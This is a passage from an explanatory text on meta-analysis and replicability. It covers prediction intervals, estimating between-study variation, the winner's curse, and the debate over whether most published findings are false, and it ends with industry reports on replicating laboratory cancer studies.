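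Border and colleagues' answer is strong against the claims that made the gene famous. Small studies with ordinary questionnaires had reported large effects, so poor measurement can't explain why a study a thousand times larger found no effect. Their answer is weaker against the newest version of the hypothesis, which specifies interviews and particular kinds of stress. They used indirect evidence to rule out many forms of that version, but their data contained no interviews.

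Many geneticists have since switched to scanning the whole genome instead of choosing genes beforehand. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a later study of other candidate genes, also found nothing significant and took this as further support for the switch. A few researchers still think that stress could matter. *New Evidence for the Role of the Blood-Brain Barrier and Inflammation*, which analysed 19,296 genes in 109,360 people, attributes some of the inconsistency in depression genetics to statistical models that handle stress poorly. A large study that measured stress by interview and fixed its analysis in advance would test what is left of the 5-HTTLPR hypothesis, and the 450 earlier studies are a poor guide to what it would find.

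## From the average effect to the effect in the next study

Ten sound trials with no shared flaw can still be a poor guide to the eleventh if the treatment works better in some settings than in others. Suppose ten trials compared a stroke-prevention drug with a placebo and their pooled odds ratio is 0.78, so the odds of a stroke were about 22% lower on the drug. This is an average over ten settings. Doctors at another hospital need to know the effect in their own patients, which may be well above or below the average even if the trials measured the average very precisely.

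In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Julian Higgins, Simon Thompson and David Spiegelhalter compared eight real trials with 80 studies they invented to have the same average effect and standard error. The real trials tested human albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, and their results differed no more than chance would explain. The invented results were widely scattered, which made their average less certain, but the larger number of studies made up for it. Someone who read only the two averages would expect the same from the next study in each case, although its result is far harder to predict from the invented set.

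### One true effect or many

Statisticians usually combine studies with one of two models. In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, they assume that every study estimates the same true effect, so the results differ only by chance. In a random-effects meta-analysis, they allow the true effect to differ between studies, and usually assume that the true effects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The mean of this distribution is the average effect, and its standard deviation, τ (tau), measures the between-study variation, or heterogeneity. If the studies are exchangeable, the true effect in the next study comes from the same distribution.

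The choice of model changes how much each study counts. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, gives the fixed-effect weight as 1 ÷ SE², where SE is the study's standard error. In the standard random-effects method the weight is 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²). Analysts apply these weights to the logarithm of the odds ratio, so that halving and doubling the odds count as effects of equal size. If one trial has a standard error of 0.05 on this scale and another has 0.2, the first counts 16 times as much in a fixed-effect analysis. It counts only 2.5 times as much in a random-effects analysis with τ = 0.15, because even a perfect measurement in one setting is limited evidence about the average over many.

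The two models can also produce the same numbers with different meanings. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, constructed two meta-analyses, each with ten trials of a blood pressure drug. Both had a pooled effect of −0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (a range showing how precisely an effect or an average is estimated) from −0.48 to −0.18. In the first, the trials agreed closely, and −0.33 was an estimate of a single true effect. In the second, the results varied widely, −0.33 was only the average, and the range for the effect in a single new setting was −0.76 to 0.09, which includes no benefit.

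Reviewers often overlook this difference. Riley and colleagues examined 44 Cochrane reviews that reported a random-effects analysis and found that none correctly described the result as an average. Of 31 reviews that did not use a random-effects model, 26 had potentially moderate or large variation between studies.

Reviews often report the variation as I², the percentage of the variability in the results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. I² is about 71% in the second blood pressure example and 0% in the first. It depends on the size of the trials as well as how much the effects vary. If τ is 0.15 and every trial has a standard error of 0.116, I² is about 62%. If each trial had four times as many patients, I² would be about 87%, and with a quarter as many it would be about 29%, although the drug's effects would vary by the same amount. Forecasts therefore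 need τ, which measures the variation on the same scale as the effect.

### Calculating the prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range expected to contain the true effect in a new, similar study. Higgins and colleagues proposed what became the standard formula:

pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the pooled estimate. The formula allows for both the variation of effects between settings (τ) and the error in the pooled estimate of their average (SE). The multiplier t comes from the t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution, to allow for uncertainty in the estimate of τ. For k studies, Higgins and colleagues used k − 2 degrees of freedom, a compromise between several suggestions. With ten studies, t is about 2.31, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution.

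For the stroke drug, suppose the pooled log odds ratio is −0.25, its standard error is 0.06 and τ is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the average is −0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.06, which converts to an odds ratio of about 0.69 to 0.88. The drug therefore almost certainly works on average.

The prediction interval uses √(0.15² + 0.06²), which is about 0.162, and multiplying that by 2.31 gives a margin of about 0.37. The log odds ratio in the next setting should therefore lie between −0.62 and 0.12, which is an odds ratio of about 0.54 to 1.13. The drug could nearly halve the odds of a stroke there or raise them slightly. The same calculation gives about an 8% chance that the true effect there is zero or harmful.

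This interval is for the true effect, which nobody observes directly. The result of the next trial will also vary by chance, so a forecast of that result has to include the new trial's own sampling error:

pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE² + SE²new).

If the new trial has a standard error of 0.2, the range for its observed odds ratio is about 0.43 to 1.41. A result of 1.3 would therefore be compatible with the ten earlier trials, even though it is in the opposite direction and far outside the confidence interval for the average.

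The table below extends the example to more trials of the same size, keeping the average and τ the same.

| Trials so far | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting | Range for the observed result of a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.54 to 1.13 | 0.43 to 1.41 |
| 40 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.57 to 1.06 | 0.47 to 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.58 to 1.05 | 0.47 to 1.28 |
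| 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.58 to 1.05 | 0.48 to 1.27 |

The confidence interval shrinks towards a single point as trials accumulate, but the prediction interval can't become narrower than the real variation in effects, here about 0.58 to 1.05. Narrowing it further would require finding out why the effects differ. If the dose explained most of the variation, for example, the prediction interval for a trial with a known dose could be much narrower. Deeks and colleagues warn that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate such causes reliably.

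Variation between settings also lowers the chance that the next trial's result will be statistically significant. An eleventh trial with 80% power to detect the pooled effect would have only about a 65% chance of a significant result in the drug's favour, after allowing for uncertainty in the average and variation between settings. A larger trial would raise that chance, but not in a setting where the drug doesn't work.

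### How often the next effect could be zero or harmful

IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, calculated prediction intervals in a sample of 3,263 meta-analyses, one from each eligible Cochrane review of a treatment issued between 2009 and 2013. The average effect was statistically significant in 920, and 479 of those had an I² above zero. In 72.4% of the 479, the prediction interval included the value for no effect, so an effect in the opposite direction was also possible. In 20.3%, the interval extended to the exact opposite of the estimate, such as an odds ratio of 2 when the pooled odds ratio was 0.5.

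The prediction interval included a null effect in 28.5% of cases when I² was below 30%, 74% when it was between 30% and 60%, and 97.6% when it was higher. IntHout and colleagues give the example of a review of seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average, steroids reduced symptom scores by 0.51 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.96). The prediction interval ran from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58, and they estimated a 14.7% chance that steroids would fail to help in a new setting.

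A prediction interval can include the value for no effect because the treatment's effects really vary that much or because there are too few studies to narrow the range, so these percentages do not mean that 72% of effective treatments fail somewhere. The typical meta-analysis in the sample had only four studies. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Péter Mátrai and colleagues argue that small numbers of studies largely explain the result, and they cite a later survey of 261 meta-analyses with a similar figure, 75%.

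But the small number of studies may not fully explain this. The share was about the same in meta-analyses with more than six studies (74.1%) as in smaller ones (69.1%). Of the 347 meta-analyses whose interval included no effect, 57% also contained at least one study that pointed in the opposite direction, though some of those will be due to chance.

### Why a few agreeing studies reveal little about τ

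The other 441 significant meta-analyses had an estimated I² of zero, which may reflect a lack of information rather than perfect consistency. When IntHout and colleagues recalculated the prediction intervals assuming a true I² of 20%, which is low by the usual standards, 74.6% of them included the value for no effect.

The most common way to estimate τ is to compare the scatter of the results with the scatter expected from chance alone. This method attributes any excess to real variation, and if there is no excess, the estimate is zero. But results can look alike by luck, especially when there are few of them. The five blood pressure trials each have a standard error of 2 points. If the drug had the same effect everywhere, the estimate of τ would be zero about 59% of the time. If τ were really 2 points, it would still be zero about 26% of the time. An estimate of zero is therefore only a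 little more than twice as likely with no variation as with quite large variation, so it is weak evidence that the effect is the same everywhere.

*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) includes data from six trials of vitamin K antagonists, such as warfarin, for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The pooled odds ratio was 0.37, and the estimate of τ² was zero. But the confidence interval for τ² ran from 0 to 0.667, and the one for I² from 0% to 75%. If τ² were 0.667, the true odds ratio would vary from about 0.08 to 1.85 between settings, so in some of them the drugs would raise the odds of a stroke. Such extreme variation is unlikely for these drugs, but the six trials alone can't rule it out.

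The standard prediction interval uses a single estimate of τ, and the multiplier t only partly allows for the error in that estimate. Statisticians check such methods by simulating thousands of meta-analyses with a known average and a known τ, generating a true effect for one more study each time, and counting how often the interval contains it. This proportion, the interval's coverage, should be 95%. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, found coverage of only about 90% in one set of simulations that imitated medical meta-analyses.

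The standard prediction interval can also be too wide. With three studies, its multiplier t is about 12.7, so the interval may be enormous. Partlett and Riley found in *Random effects meta‐analysis* that when the variation between studies is large, the conventional confidence interval for the average is too narrow unless there are at least about ten studies.

Another weakness is the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution. Suppose a drug has a log odds ratio of −0.5 in half of all settings and no effect in the other half. The average is −0.25, but no setting has that effect, and a normal curve centred there is misleading about what to expect. A handful of studies is too few to tell which pattern is true. In simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, lopsided and two-peaked distributions made little difference to average coverage. That is reassuring about the width of the interval,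 but average coverage is little guide to which effects inside it are most likely.

### Repairs to the interval

Most proposed repairs replace the single estimate of τ with a range of plausible values. Nagashima and colleagues did this with a bootstrap, which builds an interval from thousands of simulated draws. For each draw, they took a value of τ² compatible with the observed scatter, recalculated the average, and added random error for both the average and the new setting. The middle 95% of the draws forms the interval. Its coverage was close to 95% in nearly all their simulations, even with three studies.

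The bootstrap interval is usually wider than the standard one, which can reverse a conclusion. In a meta-analysis of 22 estimates of the effect of antidepressants on pain from fibromyalgia, Riley and colleagues calculated a standard interval from −0.83 to −0.02 and concluded that the drugs would help in at least 95% of settings. The bootstrap interval runs from −0.89 to 0.02, which just includes no effect. The two intervals are nearly the same as forecasts of pain relief, so whether such an interval includes no effect is a weak basis for a conclusion.

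Noma and Schwarzer changed how the simulation handles the average. They draw a value of τ², then an average from the values that are plausible given that τ², and then the effect in a new setting. In their simulations with 4 to 20 studies, coverage was generally at least as good as with the bootstrap, though the intervals were slightly wider. Coverage was somewhat above 95% in some cases with little variation. For the six trials of vitamin K antagonists, the standard interval for the odds ratio was 0.24 to 0.59 and the new one was 0.20 to 0.77. Both intervals predict a benefit from the drugs in the next setting, but the new interval allows for a much smaller one.

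The standard interval is also symmetrical around the pooled estimate, even when the results are lopsided. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part II*, removed this restriction by combining the studies' p-values. They applied their method to seven trials of steroids in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The estimate of τ² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 2.13. The standard method gave a 9% chance that steroids would fail to reduce deaths in a new setting, and theirs gave 26%. In simulations with more than three studies, their interval performed about as well as the bootstrap, so its better coverage isn't enough to decide between the two.

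Bayesian intervals also depend on the prior for τ, heavily when there are few studies. Higgins and colleagues re-analysed 14 studies that compared people with eating disorders and healthy people on a test of switching between tasks. With one common prior for τ the prediction interval was −0.12 to 0.84, and with another it was −0.01 to 0.73. Replacing the normal distribution of effects with one that allows more extreme values made less difference, and the first interval became −0.16 to 0.89.

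Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, use a Bayesian model to calculate the probability that an effect is large enough to matter in practice. They compare two invented topics with two studies each, and set the threshold for a relevant effect at 0.1. The studies disagree on the first topic, with estimates of 1.0 and −0.11, and are much closer on the second, at 0.79 and 0.39. The probability that the average effect exceeds the threshold is about 80% for both topics. They argue that researchers should also report how far the studies agree, because the second topic gives more reason to expect agreement from future studies.

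Going by their own figures, the difference seems small. The mean of τ in their model was 0.57 before any data. After two studies it was 0.60 for the first topic and 0.49 for the second, so the data had hardly changed the starting assumption. A rough calculation from these figures gives about a 70% chance, for both topics, that the true effect in a third study exceeds the threshold.

Conformal prediction does not assume a normal distribution. *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (2024) applies it to meta-analysis, on the principle that a future trial will probably not miss its predicted value by much more than past trials did. If the trials are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from the smallest miss to the largest. The weaker assumptions require more trials. With ten past trials, the new one has a 1 in 11 chance of being the worst miss, so the basic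 method can't give a finite 95% interval, which takes at least 19 trials.

No correction makes an individual prediction interval trustworthy when there are few studies, because 95% coverage is only an average over many meta-analyses. In one set of simulations by Mátrai and colleagues with five studies and large variation, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of the possible true effects, while a small number covered only 20% to 60%. These errors offset each other, so the average came out right. Mátrai and colleagues advise against presenting any prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is below 50%. Cochrane's handbook has been more lenient, accepting five studies if the funnel plot showed no asymmetry.

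For a short run, it is simpler to repeat the forecast with several values of τ, much as IntHout and colleagues did when they assumed an I² of 20%. If the five blood pressure trials found an average reduction of 5 points, the prediction interval for the true reduction in a sixth setting would be about 3.2 to 6.8 points with τ = 0, 2.2 to 7.8 with τ = 1, and 0.4 to 9.6 with τ = 2. With τ = 3, it would run from an increase of 1.7 points to a reduction of 11.7. Five trials are too few to distinguish these values reliably, so analysts have to judge which are plausible from how much the effects of similar drugs vary between settings.

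## Why true findings often fail to repeat as significant results

A repeat of a significant study may not be significant, even if the treatment works equally well everywhere and researchers measure its effect without any flaw. Chance alone can cause this, and it often does when studies are too small to detect the effect reliably.

### Criteria for a successful replication

Alongi and colleagues cite a review that lists 50 ways to judge whether a finding replicated. Most are versions of the three criteria in the forecasts for the sixth blood pressure trial: an effect in the same direction, a significant effect in the same direction, or an effect of compatible size.

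These criteria can contradict each other. Suppose the first trial found a reduction of 5 points with a standard error of 2, and a repeat of the same size finds 3.5 points. The direction matches and chance easily explains the difference in size, but the p-value is 0.08, so the repeat isn't significant. Now suppose a much larger repeat finds a reduction of 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.3. Its p-value is about 0.008, so it is significant, but its estimate is less than a fifth of the first one, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

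Perhaps the most common criterion for a successful replication is that both studies are significant in the same direction, according to *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024). This criterion's weakness is its sharp threshold. As *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* notes, a repeat with a p-value of 0.06 counts as a failure, even if its estimate is close to the original. And if the original study narrowly missed significance, no repeat can succeed, however convincing it is.

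A replication can agree with the original finding in direction without being statistically significant, but when the original findings are only noise, the directions match by chance half the time. A 50% rate of agreement is therefore the worst possible result, as *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* explains.

Whether two results are compatible in size depends on how one allows for chance. If two equally large studies measure the same effect, the repeat's estimate will fall outside the original's 95% confidence interval about 17% of the time, because that interval covers only the error in the first study. A 95% prediction interval covers the error in both studies, so the repeat's estimate will fall outside it only 5% of the time. Some researchers accept any overlap between the two confidence intervals, and two equally large studies of the same effect will fail to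 overlap only about once in 180 attempts. All these criteria are lenient with small, noisy repeats. If a tiny repeat with a standard error of 6 found that the drug raised blood pressure by 5 points, that result would still be compatible with the original reduction of 5.

A field's replication rate can vary a great deal with the criterion for a successful replication. Alongi and colleagues cite a project that repeated 18 economics experiments, in which the rate ranged from 61% to 83% across four criteria. In the SCORE project, on the social and behavioural sciences, it ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen criteria.

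### The signal-to-noise ratio

A study's chance of a significant result depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error of the estimate. If the blood pressure drug truly lowers pressure by 5 points and the trial's standard error is 2, the ratio is 2.5. Researchers can't observe this ratio because they don't know the true effect, so they use the z-value, which is the estimated effect divided by the standard error. A result is significant at the usual threshold if its z-value is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96.

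A study's z-value equals its signal-to-noise ratio plus a random error that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. To have an 80% chance of a z-value above 1.96, a study needs a ratio of 2.8, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

When a true effect is 2.8 times its standard error, about 95% of z-values fall between 0.8 and 4.8. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) point out in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* that these limits correspond to p-values of 0.42 and 0.0000016. If a drug truly lowers blood pressure by 5.6 points, two identical trials with a standard error of 2 points could report reductions of 1.6 and 9.6 points. Many readers would see the first as a failure and the second as overwhelming evidence, although the results differ only by chance.

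So several studies of a real effect will often give a mix of significant and nonsignificant results. Five studies with 80% power will all be significant only a third of the time (0.8⁵, or 33%), and the test for excess significance has to allow for this. With 60% power, the figure falls to 8%, and the most likely outcome is three significant results out of five. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth point out in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* (2017) that if two studies each have 80% power, one will be significant and the other not about a third of the time. The US Food and Drug Administration typically wants two significant trials before it approves a drug. If each trial had 80% power, a drug that works would meet that requirement only 64% of the time.

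Mixed results can even be strong evidence for an effect, as Lakens and Etz (2017) argue in *Too True to be Bad*. Suppose each of five studies has 60% power if the effect is real and a 2.5% chance of a false positive if it isn't. Getting exactly three significant results is then over 2,000 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't, so the two nonsignificant results don't refute the effect.

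### Estimating the true power of 23,551 trials

Most studies have less power than these examples assume. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect they specify in advance, but the true effect is often smaller. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, distinguish this planned power from a trial's actual power, which depends on the true effect. Nobody can calculate the actual power of a single trial, but statisticians can estimate how it varies across a large collection of trials.

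In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) analyzed the z-value of the main measure of benefit in each of 23,551 trials from Cochrane's database of systematic reviews. If every treatment were useless and every trial unbiased, these z-values would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, because only chance would move them away from zero. The actual z-values were much more spread out, and the researchers' method attributes the extra spread to real effects.

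To separate real effects from chance, van Zwet and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions, all centred on zero, to the z-values. Each z-value is the true signal-to-noise ratio plus an independent random error, so its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of theirs. The error has a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from the variance of each component gives the distribution of the true ratios. Statisticians call this deconvolution. In the third component, for example, the z-values have a standard deviation of 2.38 and a variance of 5.66. Subtracting 1 leaves 4.66, so the true ratios have a standard deviation of 2.16.

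| Share of trials | Standard deviation of z-values | Standard deviation of true signal-to-noise ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

They then drew a million true ratios from this distribution. To each one they added a random error to imitate the z-value of an original trial, and a fresh random error to the same ratio to imitate an exact repeat of the same size. Because they knew the true ratio behind every simulated trial, they could count how often the repeat was significant and how often the original had the right direction, and measure how far the original exaggerated the effect.

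The trials' median power was only 13%, compared with the 5% chance of a significant result for a useless treatment. Only 12% had power of 80% or more. About 29% of the real trials were significant, well above the median power, because a minority of trials with very high power raised the average power.

| p-value of the original trial | Share of trials | Exact repeat significant in the same direction | Original direction correct | Median exaggeration of the effect |
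|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 15% | 79% | 1.67 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 26% | 91% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 37% | 95% | 1.56 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 3% | 48% | 98% | 1.41 |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 4% | 58% | 99% | 1.35 |
| below 0.001 | 11% | 86% | nearly 100% | 1.16 |

A trial with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 had a 95% chance of being right about the direction of the effect, but an exact repeat had only a 37% chance of being significant in the same direction. In a comment on *Understanding p-values*, a post on Gelman's blog, van Zwet noted that 37% is not much more than 29%, the chance of a significant result before anyone ran the trial.

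An estimate can have the right direction without being significant, because significance is a much stricter requirement. It has the right direction if it falls on the correct side of zero, but it is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true signal-to-noise ratio is 1.5, the estimate has the right direction 93% of the time and is significant in that direction only 32% of the time.

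Real repeats are seldom exact, because the true effect usually varies between settings. The 95% is therefore the chance of being right about the effect in that trial's own setting, and the chance of being right about another hospital may be lower.

### The winner's curse

Significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A trial with the median power of 13% has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.8. Its z-value must reach 1.96 to be significant, so a significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.4 times the true effect. With 80% power, even an estimate 30% below the true effect can be significant, and the exaggeration is much milder.

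Among trials with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, half overstated the effect by at least 56%, and a quarter by at least 181%. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 90% of the time.

The median exaggeration was even higher for p-values between 0.05 and 0.1, so the problem isn't limited to results that pass the significance threshold. The cause is regression to the mean. Low signal-to-noise ratios are more common than high ones, so a z-value of 2 is more likely to come from a lower ratio and good luck than from a higher ratio and bad luck. This happens even without publication bias, although selective publication fills journals with the exaggerated results.

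Researchers who plan a repeat from the published estimate will usually make it too small. Suppose a trial has a p-value of exactly 0.05. If its estimate were exactly right, a repeat of the same size would have a 50% chance of being significant, and doubling the sample would raise that to about 80%. Using about 46,000 Cochrane trials, van Zwet and Goodman put the chance for a same-sized repeat at 29% and calculated that raising it to 80% would take a sample more than 16 times larger than the original. They also estimated that a same-sized repeat would point in the same direction 83% of the time, so it would usually match the original's direction without being significant.

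All these repeats are simulated, but a similar method has predicted real ones fairly well. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used only the original studies to estimate the distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios in experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science. Across 70 studies, their forecasts closely matched the replication rates that other researchers had found. The forecasts were also slightly more accurate overall than prediction markets in which academics traded on the outcomes, though the markets did better in social science.

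Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of being significant again in a repeat study of the same size in economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in social science. In economics, the original p-value must be below 0.00006 for that chance to reach 80%. The main cause of these low figures in their model is that many true effects are small, which leaves the original studies with little power. Publication bias can't explain them, because it changes how many results with a given p-value are published but not the true effects behind those results.

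### The argument that most findings are false

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, drew a much darker conclusion. He divided the hypotheses in a field into true and false ones, and asked what share of significant findings would be true. With R true hypotheses for every false one, a probability α of a false positive and a probability β of missing a true effect, that share is

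(1 − β)R ÷ (R − βR + α).

If a field tests 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones (R = 0.1) with 80% power and an α of 0.05, it will detect 80 of the true effects and get 50 false positives. Of these 130 significant results, 80, or 62%, are true.

Ioannidis then allowed for bias, u, the share of otherwise negative results that researchers present as positive because of flexible analysis, selective reporting or other flaws. If u is 30%, another 6 true hypotheses and 285 false ones become findings. Then 86 of the 421 findings are true, or 20%, which is his figure for an exploratory epidemiological study with adequate power. For a well-run randomised trial, with even odds beforehand and 10% bias, the figure is 85%. In most of the other situations he considered, fewer than half of the findings were true, and he inferred that most published findings are false.

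The bias term, u, strongly affects this result. With u at 30%, a significant result is only about 2.6 times as probable for a true hypothesis as for a false one. Even a study with no chance errors could not raise that ratio above 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3), much as a shared flaw limits what a run of agreeing studies can show. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many suspect, but objected that the proof is partly circular, because such a model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence.

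In his reply, Ioannidis (2007) argued that even without bias, the share of significant findings that are true would probably stay below 50% for most research other than large randomised studies. The share depends on power and on the odds, before the study, that the effect is real. In the example, removing the bias gives a share of 62% with 80% power but 29% with 20% power.

Even in his framework, successful replication quickly raises the probability that a finding is true, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. If researchers repeated the studies behind the example's 130 unbiased findings with the same power, about 64 of the 80 true findings and 2.5 of the 50 false ones would be significant again, so 96% of the findings that were significant twice would be true. This assumes that no flaw carries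 over from the first study to the second.

A low replication rate also fits the pessimistic model. In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) assumes that 10% of tested hypotheses in psychology are true and that studies have 35% power, so 44% of significant findings would be true. He derives a replication rate of 36%, the same as in a large project that repeated 100 psychology studies. This match only weakly supports his model, because the replication rate also depends on the power of the repeats. If the repeats also had 35% power, the rate would be only about 18%, so a rate of 36% implies that they had much more power.

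### The case that most significant findings have the right direction

Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek reject the division of hypotheses into true and false, arguing that effects are rarely exactly zero and that no finite study can distinguish a zero effect from a tiny one. Ioannidis's model also gives every study one of two levels of power, such as 5% for false hypotheses and 80% for true ones. Researchers could design studies that way only if they knew the true effect size in advance.

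They applied the deconvolution method to 16 collections with about 180,000 studies, from fields including medicine, economics, education and ecology. They also adjusted for publication bias by estimating how much less likely non-significant results were to be published than significant ones. The table gives their estimates for six of the collections.

| Collection | Average power | Repeat significant, if p = 0.05 | Direction correct, if p = 0.05 | Repeat significant, all significant results | Direction correct, all significant results |
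|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews | 28% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 97% |
| Clinical trial registries | 33% | 30% | 85% | 73% | 97% |
| P-values in biomedical papers | 52% | 44% | 97% | 76% | nearly 100% |
| Cognitive neuroscience | 35% | 36% | 96% | 62% | 99% |
| Main results of economics papers | 42% | 38% | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| Psychology meta-analyses | 32% | 30% | 81% | 74% | 96% |

Across all 16 collections, a result with a p-value of 0.05 had a 30% to 44% chance of being significant again and an 81% to 97% chance of having the right direction. Replication rates can therefore be low even when most results have the right direction, and van Zwet and colleagues conclude that the replication rate is a poor measure of a field's quality. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025), which uses a different method, also finds that barely significant results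 have a high probability of having the right direction.

These estimates assume that each study gives an unbiased estimate and that, although non-significant results may go unpublished, researchers report published results accurately. If a confounder biases many studies in the same direction, the estimated true effect will include that bias. Flexible analysis can also turn non-significant results into significant ones, and the adjustment for publication bias doesn't fully correct for this.

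Van Zwet and colleagues accept these limits. They call their optimism "qualified" and exclude any study when there is good reason to doubt its design or integrity. This rules out fraud and papers from paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), and it may rule out much research whose analysis was not fixed in advance. Their clearest prediction is for a new study that followed a plan registered beforehand. If its z-value is between 2 and 3, they expect about a 90% chance that the direction of the effect is right and a 50% chance that an exact repeat would be significant.

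Much of the dispute is therefore about how common bias is, which neither calculation can settle. Ioannidis chose his values of u for illustration, and the 2026 estimates leave out most kinds of bias. The rest of the dispute is about what counts as a true finding. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure by a tenth of a point has an effect in the right direction, but few patients would call it effective.

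Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, tested whether Ioannidis's conclusion depends on his sharp division between true and null effects. They simulated fields in which effects varied continuously, and counted a finding as true only if the effect was larger than half a standard deviation. With Ioannidis's values for power, bias and prior odds, the share of true findings was still below half in most situations. For the exploratory epidemiological study, the share was 17% to 19% in the more continuous versions, compared with his 20%. Bias and low power also made errors of direction more common.

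Van Zwet and colleagues cite this work as reaching conclusions similar to theirs, but it supports Ioannidis at least as much. It is a simulation in which only significant results are published, so it can't show how much bias real fields have.

Vu and Faridani call an effect near-null if a repeat of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of being significant in the right direction. In economics, they estimate that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near-null. A successful repeat lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because most repeats of real but modest effects also fail.

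In experimental social science, the chance that an effect is near null is 76% before any repeat, 82% after a failed repeat and 21% after a successful one. When an effect is near null, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has the right direction at most 77% of the time, so the probability that one of these social science findings has the right direction is at most about 83%. The social science estimates come from only 21 studies and are rough. If they are even approximately right, low replication rates in economics mostly reflect small studies of real effects, while those in social science mostly reflect effects too small to matter at the scale of the original studies.

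## How often laboratory findings in biomedicine replicate

The figures for exact repeats of clinical trials come from statistical models, but in laboratory biology several groups have repeated published experiments, using cells, animals or both. Two drug companies published their results first. Two larger and more open projects followed, one on cancer biology and one on Brazilian research.

### Two reports from drug companies

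A company that wants to develop a drug against a particular gene or protein usually starts from published work and repeats the key experiments before investing further. *Believe it or not* (Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah, 2011) reports the results of 67 such projects at the German company Bayer over the previous four years, 47 of them in cancer. The results came from a questionnaire answered by 23 heads of laboratories. The published data agreed completely with Bayer's own in only about 20% to 25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies delayed the project or, more often, ended it. It made little difference whether Bayer's scientists had copied the published method exactly or adapted it, for instance by using other cell lines.

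Begley and Ellis reported in 2012 on a decade of similar work at the American company Amgen. Its scientists had tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers, mostly on cancer, and succeeded with 6 (11%). When an attempt failed, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the original laboratory. This makes simple technical mistakes at Amgen a less likely explanation for the failures, although Begley and Ellis don't rule them out. Amgen's scientists also tested findings in additional experimental models, because a drug programme needs a result that holds in more than one, so a finding could fail even if an exact repeat would have succeeded.

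Neither report identified the papers whose findings failed to replicate or published the data from the repeats. Bayer's figure depends on scientists' judgements of whether two sets of results agreed, and Begley and Ellis gave no numerical definition of a confirmed finding. As *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* points out, outsiders therefore cannot tell why the repeats failed or criticise the basis of the claims. They also cannot recalculate the rates by another criterion.

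Begley and Ellis noted that some of Bayer's cancer projects might concern the same papers as their 53, so the two figures may not be fully independent. Amgen also deliberately selected papers that described something completely new. Surprising claims are less likely to be true to begin with, so 11% is a poor estimate of the replication rate in ordinary cancer research.

Two academic and non-profit efforts on animal models had similarly poor results. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. None of the drugs that earlier studies had reported to slow the disease in this model worked in the institute's tests. Eight of the compounds it tested also failed in clinical trials. In a programme on spinal cord injury, only two of 12 replications clearly reproduced the original finding, and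 the effect was much weaker in one of those two.

### High-profile cancer experiments

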